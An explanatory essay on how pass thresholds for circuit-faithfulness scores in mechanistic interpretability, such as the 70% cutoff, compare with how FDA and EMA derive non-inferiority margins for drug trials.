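# Setting Pass Thresholds for Interpretability Faithfulness Claims

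## What a faithfulness score measures and where 70% comes from

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains what a neural network does by working out which internal components take part in a behaviour, what each one computes, and how they pass results to each other. A modern network has far too many components to describe them all, so an explanation covers only a few. Researchers then measure how much of the network's behaviour those few account for, often as a percentage, and call the explanation faithful if the share is high.

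A pass threshold, or cutoff, is the lowest faithfulness score that counts as good enough, and a figure of 70% has now appeared in print. If the cutoff is too low, researchers will accept explanations that miss something important in the model, and if it is too high, they will reject useful ones. Drug regulators have long had to make a similar decision about how much of an established drug's benefit a new drug can give up and still be approved, but interpretability researchers have barely begun to debate where to set their cutoff.

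### Circuits, ablation and activation patching

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections said to produce a particular behaviour. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues identified the best-known example in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They gave the model unfinished sentences about two people. In one, Mary and John go to the store, and the text ends at "John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary". A language model gives every word in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the higher the logit, the more likely the word. The logit difference is the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong one, here "Mary" minus "John". Over 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small's logit difference averaged 3.56, and the model gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

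Models of this kind do much of their computation in attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and Wang and colleagues traced the task to 26 of them. Some of these detect that a name has appeared twice, others steer attention away from that name, and others copy the remaining name to the output.

To test what those heads can do by themselves, an experimenter ablates the other heads while the model runs. Ablation replaces a component's activation (the numbers it passes on) with a reference value that removes its contribution. Zero is an obvious but arbitrary choice, because later components may depend on a certain average level of input. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zero and instead used the component's mean activation over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, which removes the clue to the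 answer. Other researchers substitute the component's activation on a different input.

Activation patching tests a circuit by restoring information, whereas ablation removes it. The experimenter first runs the model on the original sentence (the clean run) and saves the activations. The experimenter then runs the model on an altered sentence (the corrupted run), for instance one in which Mary gives the drink, so that the right answer becomes "John". A third run uses the altered sentence again but replaces the circuit's activations with the saved ones. If the output shifts back towards "Mary", the circuit carries information that determines the name.

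### The recovery formula

Recovery is the share of the gap between the corrupted run and the clean run that the circuit restores:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 4.0 in the clean run and −1.0 in the corrupted run, where the negative sign means that the model now prefers "John". Patching the circuit raises the difference to 2.5. This recovers 2.5 − (−1.0) = 3.5 units of the original gap of 4.0 − (−1.0) = 5.0 units, so recovery is 3.5 / 5.0, or 70%. The explanation does not account for the remaining 1.5 units, or 30%.

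The formula predates the 70% cutoff. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) gave nearly the same formula, with a fully ablated model in place of the corrupted run, and credited it to earlier work. Subtracting the baseline matters because even a model with every head ablated produces some logit difference, which should not count toward a circuit's score.

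A score of 0% means that patching changed nothing, and 100% means that it fully restored the clean output, but scores can fall outside that range. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) looked for circuits that process garden-path sentences, which lead the reader into a wrong first interpretation. The circuit for one type of sentence scored 20%, and another type's scored 348%. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give two causes of scores outside the range. The clean and corrupted runs may differ so little that the formula divides by a number close to zero, and a patched run can overshoot the clean one or fall below the corrupted one. A threshold of "at least 70%" would pass the 348% circuit, even though a circuit that exaggerates the model's behaviour more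 than threefold reproduces it poorly.

### Sufficiency and necessity

A circuit is sufficient for a behaviour if it reproduces the behaviour when the rest of the model is ablated or corrupted. It is necessary if removing it destroys the behaviour. High recovery is evidence of sufficiency only. To test necessity, the experimenter ablates the circuit and leaves the rest of the model intact.

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, ran both tests. They prompted GPT-2 small with sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and measured the total probability it assigned to possible end years (33 and above) minus the total it assigned to impossible ones. The full model scored 81.7%. When only their circuit received the true start year and the rest of the model received sentences with the start year changed to 01, the score was 72.7%. When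 only the circuit received the changed sentences, the score fell to −36.6%, meaning the model gave more probability to impossible end years than to possible ones. They concluded that the circuit was necessary and "mostly sufficient".

A component may be necessary but not sufficient because the real mechanism lies downstream of it. Ablating the component then breaks everything after it, but restoring it alone recovers none of the behavior. Redundancy produces the reverse case, in which components are sufficient but not necessary. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the heads that copy the name to the output, the logit difference dropped by only 5% because backup heads copied the name instead.

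Redundancy also limits what a high sufficiency score can prove. Wang and colleagues imagine a model that runs two identical circuits but needs only one to succeed. An explanation that names just one would score perfectly but miss half the mechanism. They found something similar in their own data. They measured faithfulness as the distance between the circuit's average logit difference and the full model's, so lower is better. Their 26-head circuit scored 0.46, while a cruder circuit without the backup heads scored 0.1. Only further ablations, applied to each circuit and to the full model, showed that the cruder circuit was less complete.

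Definitions vary from paper to paper. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) measures sufficiency as the circuit's accuracy when it runs alone and necessity as the model's accuracy without the circuit. It uses "faithfulness" only for a statistical distance between the circuit's predicted probabilities and the model's, so a 70% cutoff could not apply to it.

### The search for a reason

The 70% cutoff appears in Mechanistic Validity, an online framework for judging claims about circuits. The framework groups the evidence for a claim under five kinds of validity, each with its own criteria, and states that no single high score validates a claim. Under *Criterion I2 — Sufficiency*, a researcher can test a circuit in two ways. One is to ablate everything outside the circuit and check that it reaches at least 70% of the full model's performance. The other is to patch the circuit into a corrupted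 run, where recovery of 70% or more is "a standard threshold". The page doesn't cite a source for this standard or explain why the number is 70%.

Nor does the more formal version of the same criterion, in Mechanistic Validity's *Internal Validity*, which carries the date 16 May 2026. It grades sufficiency in bands: strong above 0.90, moderate from 0.70 to 0.90, weak from 0.50 to 0.70, and absent below that. It also uses a different formula, the circuit's score divided by the full model's score, with no corrupted baseline. The worked example above then comes out as 2.5 / 4.0, or 62.5%, and fails. The shortfall is 1.5 units either way, but one formula divides it by 5.0 and the other by 4.0. (For necessity the same page sets the bar at just 0.10, provided random components of equal number stay below 0.05, again without a reason. It also misreads the 0.46 of Wang and colleagues as the logit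 difference left after ablating the name-copying heads, when it is the shortfall of the whole circuit running alone.)

The framework requires pre-specification, which means fixing the threshold and the analysis before seeing the results. Under Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion C1 — Falsifiability*, researchers must name in advance a result that would falsify their claim, including a threshold value. According to Mechanistic Validity's *Construct Validity*, no published circuit paper known to the framework's writers has done this. Pre-specification stops researchers from lowering the cutoff to match their score, but it doesn't determine what the cutoff should be. A threshold of 40% would also satisfy the rule if it were announced in advance.

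Perhaps the 70% threshold rests on precedent. The sufficiency criterion lists three published circuits as reference points, all on GPT-2 small: 87% for the circuit of Wang and colleagues, 89.5% for that of Hanna and colleagues, and 93% for one that handles subject–verb agreement. All three exceed 70%, but none was a pass mark. Each is the circuit's score divided by the full model's, rather than a result of the recovery formula printed just above them. Wang and colleagues divided 3.10 by 3.56 and didn't say what would have counted as failure. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* showed that the 87% also changes with details of the method. Hanna and colleagues set no cutoff either, though they hinted at one when they wrote that a circuit recovered "only" 67.8% on a related task and added components until it reached 90.3%.

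The framework credits the 93% to "Lazo et al. 2025", but it probably comes from Africa (2025), *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2*. Mechanistic Validity's *Measurement Validity* lists the underlying figures, 0.65 for the circuit and 0.70 for the model, as logit differences. In Africa's paper, the same figures are accuracies that measure how often the circuit and the model chose the right one of two verb forms. Guessing would be right half the time, so the model beat guessing by 0.20 and the circuit by 0.15. With guessing as the baseline, the circuit kept 75% of the model's ability. Africa added heads until the circuit came within a tolerance of the full model, but gave no figure for the tolerance.

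The 70% figure may also come from one of two other numbers. Barez and colleagues remark that a circuit "typically explains 60–80% of behavioural variance", a range centred on 70%. They cite no source for it, and share of variance is a different quantity from recovery. Even a well-sourced range would only describe what circuits tend to score, so a cutoff taken from it would only judge circuits relative to one another. The other number is a reliability of 0.7. Reliability is the share of the variation in a set of scores that reflects real differences rather than measurement error. Mechanistic Validity's *Measurement Theory* cites Nunnally, whose 1978 textbook on psychological testing is a common authority for treating 0.7 as acceptable, and adds that such thresholds "are not universal laws". We can only guess whether the sufficiency criterion's 70% came from Nunnally's 0.7. Even if it did,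 that would not justify the criterion, because a perfectly reliable test can consistently show that a circuit recovers 20%.

Neither the framework nor the circuit papers that can be matched to its reference figures give a reason for 70%, which is a recent convention. Other papers use different thresholds. In *The Validation Gap* (2025), a study of how language models check arithmetic, the search for a circuit starts with the 100 highest-scoring connections and adds 20 at a time until faithfulness is between 99% and 101%. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) requires at least 85% faithfulness to call something a circuit.

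That last paper also shows how much the choice of threshold can matter. It compares a standard model with a robust one, trained on inputs designed to mislead it, to see which needs the smaller circuit for Wang and colleagues' task. The table gives the first circuit size tested that reached each level of faithfulness.

| Faithfulness required | Connections needed, standard model | Connections needed, robust model |
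|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

At 70% faithfulness, the standard model's circuit is about half the size of the robust model's, but at 95% it is eight times as large. A researcher who adopted 70% because it was the usual threshold would therefore publish the opposite finding from one who adopted 90%. The paper sets a minimum of 85%, which excludes the only level at which the standard model had the smaller circuit, so its result depends heavily on the justification for that minimum. The paper's reason is that circuits below 85% do not reproduce the behaviour well enough.

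Barez and colleagues' survey proposes a scheme for evaluating interpretability claims, with scores for necessity and sufficiency among many others, and lists "threshold arbitrariness" among the scheme's limitations. They write that thresholds "may lack theoretical grounding and will need empirical calibration". Calibrating them would mean measuring how explanations already known to be right or wrong score. Nobody has done that for the best-studied circuit in the field. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* asks whether that circuit's 87% is "good" and finds the number hard to interpret without such a standard.

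### What a justified cutoff must settle

A 70% cutoff means little until the claim specifies the scale, the baseline and the sentences. In the worked example, recovery is 70% when measured in logit differences. Converting the same three runs to the probability of choosing "Mary" over "John" gives 98%, 27% and 92%, and recovery rises to about 92%. Both figures are correct, so a 70% cutoff is stricter on the logit scale than on the probability scale.

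A faithfulness score also depends for its meaning on what a wrong explanation would score. Africa's circuit for plural subjects chose the right verb form 53% of the time, against 88% for the full model. That is a ratio of 60%, which is close to a pass, but guessing at random would be right 50% of the time and score 57%. If guessing scored only 5%, a circuit that scored 60% would be a real discovery.

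With a 70% cutoff, an explanation can miss 30% of the effect and still count as supported. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the explanation is for and where the missing part lies. A circuit can average 70% by falling a little short on every sentence, or by working perfectly on most sentences and failing completely on the rest. Anyone relying on the explanation to predict how a model will behave would want to know which of these happened.

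Finally, a score would change somewhat if it were measured on a different set of test sentences. Wang and colleagues reported no margin of error for their 87%. Mechanistic Validity gives a hypothetical example in which resampling the test sentences produces a standard deviation of six percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval around 87% runs from 75% to 99%. With the same standard deviation, the interval around a measured 70% would run from about 58% to 82%. A researcher would therefore need to measure well above 70% to be confident that the true recovery was at least 70%.

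## How drug regulators derive a non-inferiority margin

A company can usually prove that a new drug works by testing it against a placebo. That trial is unethical when doctors already have a drug that prevents death or lasting injury, because patients in the placebo group would go without it. The company can instead compare its drug with the existing one. A slightly less effective drug may still be worth approving, for example if it is safer, so the regulator needs a limit on how much less effective it can be, called the non-inferiority margin. If a circuit must restore at least 70% of an effect to pass, the corresponding limit is the 30% it may fail to restore.

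*Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance to companies, describes two steps for setting the margin. Statisticians first use past trials to estimate the size of the established drug's benefit. Doctors then judge how much of that benefit patients can acceptably lose.

### What the trial must show

Call the benefit of the established drug C and the benefit of the new drug T. C − T is then what patients lose by taking the new drug, and M is the margin. The analysis starts from an assumption that the new drug is unacceptable, and the company needs data that rule this out:

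- Assumption to reject: C − T ≥ M (the new drug is worse by M or more)
- Claim to establish: C − T < M (the new drug is worse by less than M, or is no worse at all)

Any trial estimates C − T with some error, so statisticians calculate a 95% confidence interval, a range that would contain the true value in 95% of trials. The new drug passes only if the upper end of the interval is below M. Suppose the margin is 5 percentage points and a trial estimates a loss of 1 point. The drug passes if the interval runs from −2 to 4, but fails if a smaller trial gives the same estimate with an interval from −4 to 6. By the same rule, a circuit with a measured recovery of exactly 70% would fail a 70% cutoff.

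The name of the test is a little misleading, because a new drug can be clearly worse than the established one and still count as non-inferior. In this example, that happens if the interval runs from 1 to 4. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on the Choice of the Non-Inferiority Margin* (2005), the margin is wrong if such a result would be unacceptable.

Some trials need a limit in both directions. A company that copies a biological drug has to show that its copy is neither much weaker nor much stronger than the original. For these trials, EMA's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) requires the whole confidence interval to lie inside an equivalence margin, from −Δ to +Δ. A two-sided test with any sensible upper limit would also reject the garden-path circuit that scored 348%.

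### Estimating the whole effect

Without a placebo group, a trial can't show by itself that the new drug works, since two useless drugs would also perform alike. The rest of the proof has to come from earlier trials of the established drug against placebo. If the established drug beats placebo by 10 points and the new drug is less than 10 points worse than the established one, the new drug must beat placebo too. The FDA calls the entire effect that the established drug is assumed to have in the new trial M1. M1 is the largest margin that could show the new drug works. If M1 is set at 10 but the established drug's real effect in the new trial is only 8 points, a new drug that is no better than placebo could still pass.

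The usual way to calculate M1 is the fixed-margin method, which FDA illustrates with reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. In pooled data from all available placebo-controlled trials, the established drug, streptokinase, lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points, and the lower limit of the 95% confidence interval was 2.1 points. FDA used 2.1 points as M1 because the true benefit could easily be smaller than the best estimate.

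M1 depends on which trials go into the pool. FDA wants every relevant trial included, since dropping one in which the established drug failed would make M1 too large. A single past trial can't show how much the effect varies between trials, so in that case FDA suggests using the lower limit of a 99% interval to be more cautious.

Sometimes the past trials don't support any margin. Between 1974 and 1980, researchers published six large trials of aspirin for preventing death after a heart attack. Five favoured aspirin, but in the largest, 10.9% of patients on aspirin died, against 9.7% on placebo. A pooled analysis of all six put the death rate on aspirin at 0.86 of the rate on placebo, with an interval from 0.69 to 1.08. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, so there is no reliable benefit for a new drug to preserve. The FDA concludes that a company can't use aspirin as the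 established drug in a non-inferiority trial of mortality, and that leaving out the largest trial without a good clinical or scientific reason would be invalid.

Even a cautious lower limit may be too high for the new trial. For instance, if the established drug worked less well in women and the new trial enrols many more women, M1 should be lowered. FDA calls this discounting and asks that it be based on specific doubts and available data. It advises against an automatic rule such as halving M1. It also accepts reasons for a less cautious estimate, such as evidence that the two drugs act on the body in similar ways.

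Fleming, Odem-Davis and colleagues (2011), in *Some essential considerations in the design and conduct of non-inferiority trials*, describe a less obvious reason to discount an established drug's measured benefit. Companies tend to choose an established drug with impressive past results, and the best result among many is probably partly luck. Fleming and colleagues call this "random high" bias. Their example is erlotinib, which gave the best result among many drugs that researchers had tried adding to the standard chemotherapy for advanced pancreatic cancer. Its benefit was modest and probably overestimated, in which case the benefit of a new drug that matched it would be overestimated too.

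Fleming and colleagues insist on correcting for such biases separately from deciding how much of the effect to preserve. The correction deals with uncertainty about the facts, while the decision depends on what patients can tolerate. A single percentage covering both is hard to defend or revise, because nobody can tell how much of it is for each purpose. The unexplained 70% for circuits has this problem.

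### Deciding how much patients can lose

If a trial rules out a loss of effect as large as M1, the new drug has some effect, but that effect might be tiny. A tiny effect is rarely good enough for a serious illness, so regulators normally use a smaller margin, M2, which is the largest loss of effect they judge clinically acceptable. M2 can never exceed M1, because a trial with a margin larger than M1 couldn't show that the new drug had any effect, even if doctors thought the larger difference was unimportant.

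For reteplase, a new clot-dissolving drug, the clinical judgment was that it should lose no more than half of streptokinase's benefit. Half of 2.1 points is 1.05, so the reteplase trial, INJECT, had to rule out an increase in the death rate of 1.05 percentage points, or about 10 extra deaths per 1,000 patients. It did, and FDA approved the drug. The rule was stricter than "half" suggests, because M1 (the 2.1 points) was already a cautious figure. If streptokinase's true benefit was the best estimate of 2.6 points, a loss of 1.05 would be 40% of it.

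Some critics object that M2 holds new drugs to a higher standard than old ones, which only had to beat a placebo. Fleming and colleagues agree that the standard is higher and argue that it should be. Among the pneumonia patients over 50 they cite, 50% died within 21 days without specific treatment, compared with 16% of those given early antibiotics. A new antibiotic with a third of that benefit would easily beat a placebo, but about 39% of patients would die, so replacing the older antibiotics with it would cause more deaths. The argument is strongest for illnesses like this one, and Fleming and colleagues say it might not apply where a placebo group would be ethical.

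According to Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes*, drug companies objected instead to the definition of M2 in FDA's 2010 draft, which they found vague and subjective, and the agency didn't provide a new one in the final version. FDA openly treats M2 as a judgment. It asks companies to consider how serious the outcome is, how large the established drug's benefit is and how safe each drug is, but it has no formula for combining these factors.

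FDA is therefore stricter about M1 than about M2. If a trial fails to rule out a loss of M1, the new drug may not work at all, and FDA would rarely accept the trial. If M2 was set at 50% of M1 and the trial ruled out only a loss of 52%, FDA might still accept the result, because the drug clearly has an effect.

### What the new trial takes for granted

The calculation assumes that the established drug works as well in the new trial as it did in the old ones, which is called the constancy assumption. It can fail if the patients are different, doctors now prescribe other drugs alongside, or researchers measure the outcome differently. The FDA gives the example of ACE inhibitors, which reduced deaths from heart failure in trials where patients took few other drugs. Patients now also take beta blockers and spironolactone, and nobody knows whether adding ACE inhibitors to these drugs still reduces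 deaths as much.

Pneumonia trials show how a useless drug could pass when the constancy assumption fails. According to Fleming and colleagues, there is good evidence that antibiotics prevent many deaths in patients who are elderly or have bacteria in their blood, but recent non-inferiority trials have typically enrolled patients at lower risk. Few of these patients would die on any treatment. A new antibiotic that did nothing could therefore have nearly the same death rate as the established one, and pass under a margin derived from data on much sicker patients.

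A trial also needs assay sensitivity, the ability to detect a difference between treatments if one exists. For FDA, this means that the established drug would have beaten placebo by at least M1 if the trial had included a placebo group. Even well-run trials of treatments for depression, anxiety and pain often fail to distinguish an effective drug from placebo, so a finding that two drugs perform alike in these trials may mean very little.

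Running a trial badly can also destroy its assay sensitivity. If patients skip doses, drop out or receive the wrong drug, or if staff measure outcomes badly, the two groups tend to look more alike. If no patient in either group took any medicine, the expected difference would be zero. This makes a bad drug more likely to pass a non-inferiority trial, whereas in a placebo trial it makes a good drug more likely to fail, which gives the company a reason to be careful. FDA warns that statisticians usually can't correct for poor quality afterwards.

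EMA's draft asks companies to plan in advance how they will check for these problems. They should compare the new trial with earlier ones on the established drug's results, the types of patients, the departures from the protocol and the amount of missing data. If the established drug performed differently than the company assumed, the margin may no longer be appropriate.

A trial that compares the new drug, the established drug and placebo would measure the established drug's whole effect directly. In 2005, EMA recommended this design wherever possible, and the draft still describes it as scientifically ideal, though often hard to justify ethically. Interpretability researchers can run the equivalent whenever they like. In the recovery formula, the corrupted run corresponds to placebo, the clean run to the established drug, and the patched run to the new drug. In the earlier worked example,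 M1 is the gap of 5.0 between the clean and corrupted runs, and the circuit lost 1.5 of it. The researcher has measured M1 on the same sentences, so there is no need to estimate it from historical trials. Constancy becomes a concern only when someone relies on the score for different inputs or a different version of the model. Measuring M1 directly doesn't make M2 any easier to choose than it is in medicine.

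### Half of an effect depends on the scale

Constancy can hold for a drug's relative effect but not its absolute effect. In a hypothetical example from the FDA, the established drug lowers the rate of treatment failure from 80% to 60% in one study and from 20% to 15% in another. It prevents a quarter of failures in both studies, but the absolute benefit is 20 percentage points in the first and 5 in the second. If regulators set M1 at 20 points and the new trial's patients resembled those in the second study, a useless drug would be only 5 points worse than the established one and would pass easily.

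Something similar happened with clot-dissolving drugs. In the streptokinase trials, the death rate among patients on placebo was falling over time, which made it harder to assume a fixed benefit of 2.1 points. For later drugs, FDA used relative risk, the death rate on one treatment divided by the death rate on another.

The calculation for one of those drugs, tenecteplase, takes an extra step. The established drug was alteplase, and past trials indicated that it reduced the risk of death by at least 0.22, to 0.78 of the risk on placebo. M1 was therefore 0.22. FDA again required the new drug to keep at least half of the effect, so M2 was 0.11 and the risk on tenecteplase could be at most 0.89 of the risk on placebo. But the new trial compared tenecteplase with alteplase, so the limit had to be a ratio between those two drugs:

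0.89 / 0.78 = 1.14

The death rate on tenecteplase could be up to 14% higher than on alteplase. In the trial, called ASSENT II, the upper confidence limit was 1.104, and FDA approved the drug. Multiplying 1.104 by 0.78 gives 0.86, which means that tenecteplase preserved at least 0.14 of the 0.22, or about 63% of M1. (For both tenecteplase and reteplase, FDA used a one-sided 95% limit, which lets an unacceptable drug through up to 5% of the time. The usual two-sided interval allows 2.5%.)

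The margin that preserves half of a drug's effect depends on the scale used, as FDA's example of ximelagatran shows. Ximelagatran was a proposed alternative to warfarin, which prevents strokes in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Six placebo-controlled trials of warfarin gave a pooled relative risk of 0.361, with an upper confidence limit of 0.527. The risk without warfarin would therefore be at least 1 / 0.527 = 1.898 times as high, which FDA used as M1. FDA halved M1 on a logarithmic scale, which means taking its square root, to get an M2 of 1.378. The method used for tenecteplase would instead have halved the risk reduction of 0.473, giving a margin of about 1.45.

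The choice made no difference to the result for ximelagatran. Its estimated risk was 1.39 times that of warfarin, with a confidence interval from 0.91 to 2.12. The upper limit was above both M1 and M2, so the trial didn't even show that ximelagatran was better than no treatment. The interval also included 1, so a conventional test would have found no significant difference between the drugs, and a careless reader might have concluded that they were equally good.

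A circuit's recovery depends on the scale in the same way. Regulators deal with this by fixing the scale along with the margin, ideally choosing a scale on which the effect has been stable across past studies.

### Combining the old and new trials

The fixed-margin method uses two 95% confidence intervals, one from the past trials to set M1 and one from the new trial to test the drug, so statisticians also call it the 95%-95% method. An alternative, the synthesis method, merges both sets of data into one estimate of how the new drug would compare with placebo:

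T − P = (T − C) + (C − P)

Here P is the result on placebo. The new trial supplies T − C, and the past trials supply C − P. Each has a standard error, which measures how far the estimate is likely to be from the true value. With SE_N for the new trial and SE_H for the historical ones, the synthesis method uses

√(SE_H² + SE_N²)

as the standard error of the total. This is the normal formula for adding two independent estimates. The fixed-margin method is mathematically equivalent to using

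SE_H + SE_N

which is always larger. It treats both estimates as if they had erred in the same unfavourable direction, which makes it harder for a drug to pass.

In EMA's example, an established drug beats placebo by 13 points, with an interval from 10 to 16. M1 is the lower limit, 10. A margin of 4 would preserve at least (10 − 4) / 10 = 60% of that effect. The new trial then finds that the new drug is 5 points better than the established one, with an interval from −1 to 11. The new drug could be 1 point worse but is unlikely to be 4 points worse, so it passes. Both methods estimate the new drug's advantage over placebo at 13 + 5 = 18 points and differ only in the uncertainty of that estimate.

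| | Fixed margin | Synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 1.53 + 3.06 = 4.59 | √(1.53² + 3.06²) = 3.42 |
| 95% interval for the new drug's advantage over placebo | 9.0 to 27.0 | 11.3 to 24.7 |

The synthesis method can succeed with fewer patients because its interval is narrower. However, it relies just as heavily on the constancy assumption and makes no allowance for small violations of it. It also never sets a margin in points or deaths. Before the trial, the company specifies only the fraction of the effect to preserve, so doctors can't judge then whether the loss would be acceptable.

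The two agencies draw different conclusions from this. FDA prefers the fixed-margin method for ruling out M1, where a mistake would mean approving a useless drug, and allows the synthesis method for M2. Under its draft, EMA might accept the synthesis method for showing that a drug beats placebo, if the company justifies it and preserves a fraction of the effect notably above zero. To show that a drug isn't unacceptably worse than the established one, EMA wants a clinical reason for the margin, which it considers possible only with a fixed margin.

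### Why a preserved fraction is not enough

EMA's draft distinguishes absolute efficacy, which means that the new drug beats placebo, from relative efficacy, which means that it isn't worse than the established drug by more than a clinically acceptable amount. Preserving a fraction of the established drug's effect helps establish absolute efficacy, because it leaves some room for error if the constancy assumption is slightly wrong. For relative efficacy, the draft states that a fraction "does not provide a clinical justification per se", so a company must also explain what losing the rest of the effect would mean for patients.

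A fraction of a large benefit can itself be large. In the pneumonia example, antibiotics lowered the death rate from 50% to 16%, a benefit of 34 percentage points. Requiring a new drug to preserve half of that benefit would allow up to 17 more deaths per 100 patients. Half of streptokinase's M1, by contrast, was about one death per 100.

EMA suggests that companies can justify the margin better by looking for earlier trials in which doctors judged a difference of a particular size to be irrelevant, and by consulting specialists and patient representatives. The margin should also be considerably smaller than the effect of the weakest treatment that doctors still accept as effective. These sources don't determine the margin automatically, but readers can check the justification against them.

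Sometimes a company can't recruit enough patients to test the margin it can justify. EMA's draft says that it is then "not good practice to define an arbitrary achievable margin", and that the company should acknowledge that it can't demonstrate efficacy to the expected standard. FDA is more lenient and lets the practical size of a trial influence M2. That makes more trials possible, but the margin then partly reflects how large a trial the company could run, which has no bearing on how much loss is safe. The same objection would apply to a recovery cutoff chosen because current circuits can reach it.

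The agencies also disagree about benefits that a company merely expects. FDA allows a wider M2 for a drug with fewer serious side effects or another important advantage. Under EMA's draft, a company planning a trial can't use an assumed advantage to justify a wider margin. It should instead show that the drug beats placebo and then demonstrate the advantage as a separate result, which the regulator can weigh against any loss of efficacy. Both agencies require the company to choose the margin before it sees the results, and EMA strongly discourages later changes because it is hard to prove that the data didn't influence them.

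EMA's *Draft guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) is slightly more permissive than the guideline it will replace. In 2005, EMA said that it was inappropriate to define a margin as a proportion of the established drug's advantage over placebo, and that sample size should play no part in the choice. The 2025 draft accepts a proportion as a statistical safeguard. Consultation closed on 31 May 2026, but EMA's web page still listed the guideline as a draft in August.

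## Regulatory limits that rest on convention

FDA and EMA both leave the last step in setting a margin to judgment, but companies and reviewers usually adopt a number that others have used before. Examples are half the effect of a heart drug, 10 to 20 percentage points for an antibiotic, 80–125% for a generic drug, and risk ratios of 1.8 and 1.3 for a diabetes drug. Only some of these have gained better support since regulators adopted them.

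### Half the effect of a heart drug

The 50% rule goes back to the clot-dissolving drugs. According to Pink Sheet, a trade publication on drug regulation, Boehringer Mannheim asked FDA's cardiovascular advisers to consider a trial of 5,000 heart-attack patients. Boehringer didn't name its drug, but the figures suggest it was reteplase. The company planned to rule out a loss of 2.1 percentage points, the whole benefit it assumed for the existing drugs, and argued that this would prove its drug better than placebo.

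The advisers voted unanimously that this wasn't enough. One adviser, Salim Yusuf, objected that a drug could pass while being only half as effective as the existing ones, and called accepting that "a value judgment". He wanted new drugs to keep at least two-thirds or three-quarters of the effect. The committee concluded that a convincing trial would need about 20,000 patients.

That figure is roughly what a 50% rule requires. A confidence interval narrows with the square root of the number of patients, so halving the margin takes four times as many patients. Cutting it from 2.1 points to 1.05 raises the number needed from 5,000 to 20,000.

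FDA did settle on 50%, but INJECT, the trial the company eventually ran, had only 6,010 patients. BioWorld's *FDA panel recommends approval of reteplase* gives death rates of 9% on reteplase and 9.5% on streptokinase. With those rates, the upper confidence limit for excess deaths on reteplase was about 0.7 points, inside the 1.05-point margin. If the two groups had died at the same rate, the limit would have been about 1.2 points and reteplase would have failed. An FDA reviewer estimated that reteplase kept about 65% of streptokinase's benefit, which matches the worst case in the trial's confidence interval, a loss of 0.7 points from streptokinase's 2.1-point benefit.

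The advisers recommended approval, though some thought the 50% threshold was too low. Alastair Wood, a pharmacologist on the panel, imagined offering his sick mother two cups of medicine and telling her that one was at least 50% as good as the other. He wanted a threshold of 75%. According to BioWorld, this would require trials four or five times as large as INJECT. The FDA approved reteplase in late 1996, according to *Trials demonstrate clot-busting superiority*.

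By 2016, FDA could describe 50% as usual practice in trials of cardiovascular outcomes. Its medical reason is that the effects in this field may be small, so a new drug needs to keep at least half. It is also frank about the practical reason. Stricter margins are unusual "even if this might be clinically reasonable", because they usually make a trial too large to run. If a new drug must keep a fraction f of the effect, and is really as good as the old one, the number of patients is proportional to 1/(1 − f)²:

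| Share of the effect to keep | Patients needed, compared with the 50% rule |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 60% | 1.6 times as many |
| 67% | 2.3 times as many |
| 75% | 4 times as many |
| 90% | 25 times as many |

The same reasoning can make the rule stricter. When the established drug has a large effect, the FDA may ask a new drug to keep more than half of that effect, since a trial of practical size can then show that it does.

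Drug regulators can fairly consider cost. Lloyd Fisher, a statistician on the committee that rejected the 5,000-patient plan, warned that demanding too much certainty could slowly inhibit the development of new drugs. Interpretability researchers can't appeal to cost in the same way, because running more sentences through a model costs far less than recruiting patients.

The 50% rule has also spread to other fields. FDA applied it to Xeloda, a pill for advanced colorectal cancer, in two trials against the standard chemotherapy. One trial ruled out a loss of more than 39% of the survival benefit, but the other ruled out only a loss of more than 90%. FDA relaxed the criterion because it had two trials, and also relied on better tumour responses and Xeloda's chemical similarity to the older drug. *Study Design Considerations for the Evaluation of Pancreatic Enzyme Replacement Therapy*, on drugs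 for people with cystic fibrosis, cites FDA for a typical minimum of 50% but adds that the right fraction depends on context. Small effects on deaths and strokes are a poor reason for using 50% in a trial of digestive enzymes.

The 50% figure has been in use for three decades without a clinical argument to support it. *Interpretation of active-control randomised trials* still calls it a convention and notes that some researchers want a higher figure. The paper also calls the usual logarithmic scale for measuring the preserved effect arbitrary.

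### The dispute over M2

Some statisticians have argued that regulators shouldn't require a preserved fraction. When FDA published a draft of its guidance in 2010, the European Federation of Statisticians in the Pharmaceutical Industry (EFSPI) replied that ruling out a loss of M1 should be enough. EFSPI's *Comments on Draft FDA "Guidance for Industry"* cited a 2008 white paper that also argued for a single standard of proof, written by an expert team at PhRMA, the US drug industry's trade association. FDA's advisers had rejected essentially the same proposal from Boehringer Mannheim.

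EFSPI mainly argued that M2 sets a double standard, because a company running a placebo trial doesn't have to show how its drug compares with an existing one. If an indirect comparison with placebo is less reliable, regulators can allow for that by reducing M1. EFSPI thought the existence of an effective treatment, not the design of the trial, should decide whether a new drug must preserve some of that treatment's effect.

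The federation also considered M2 too subjective to work as a standard, because companies consult different doctors and so will arrive at different margins for the same disease. It asked how a drug that lost half of the established effect could count as "non-inferior" when companies design ordinary trials to detect smaller differences than that. It also questioned whether any margin above zero was defensible in a trial that counts deaths.

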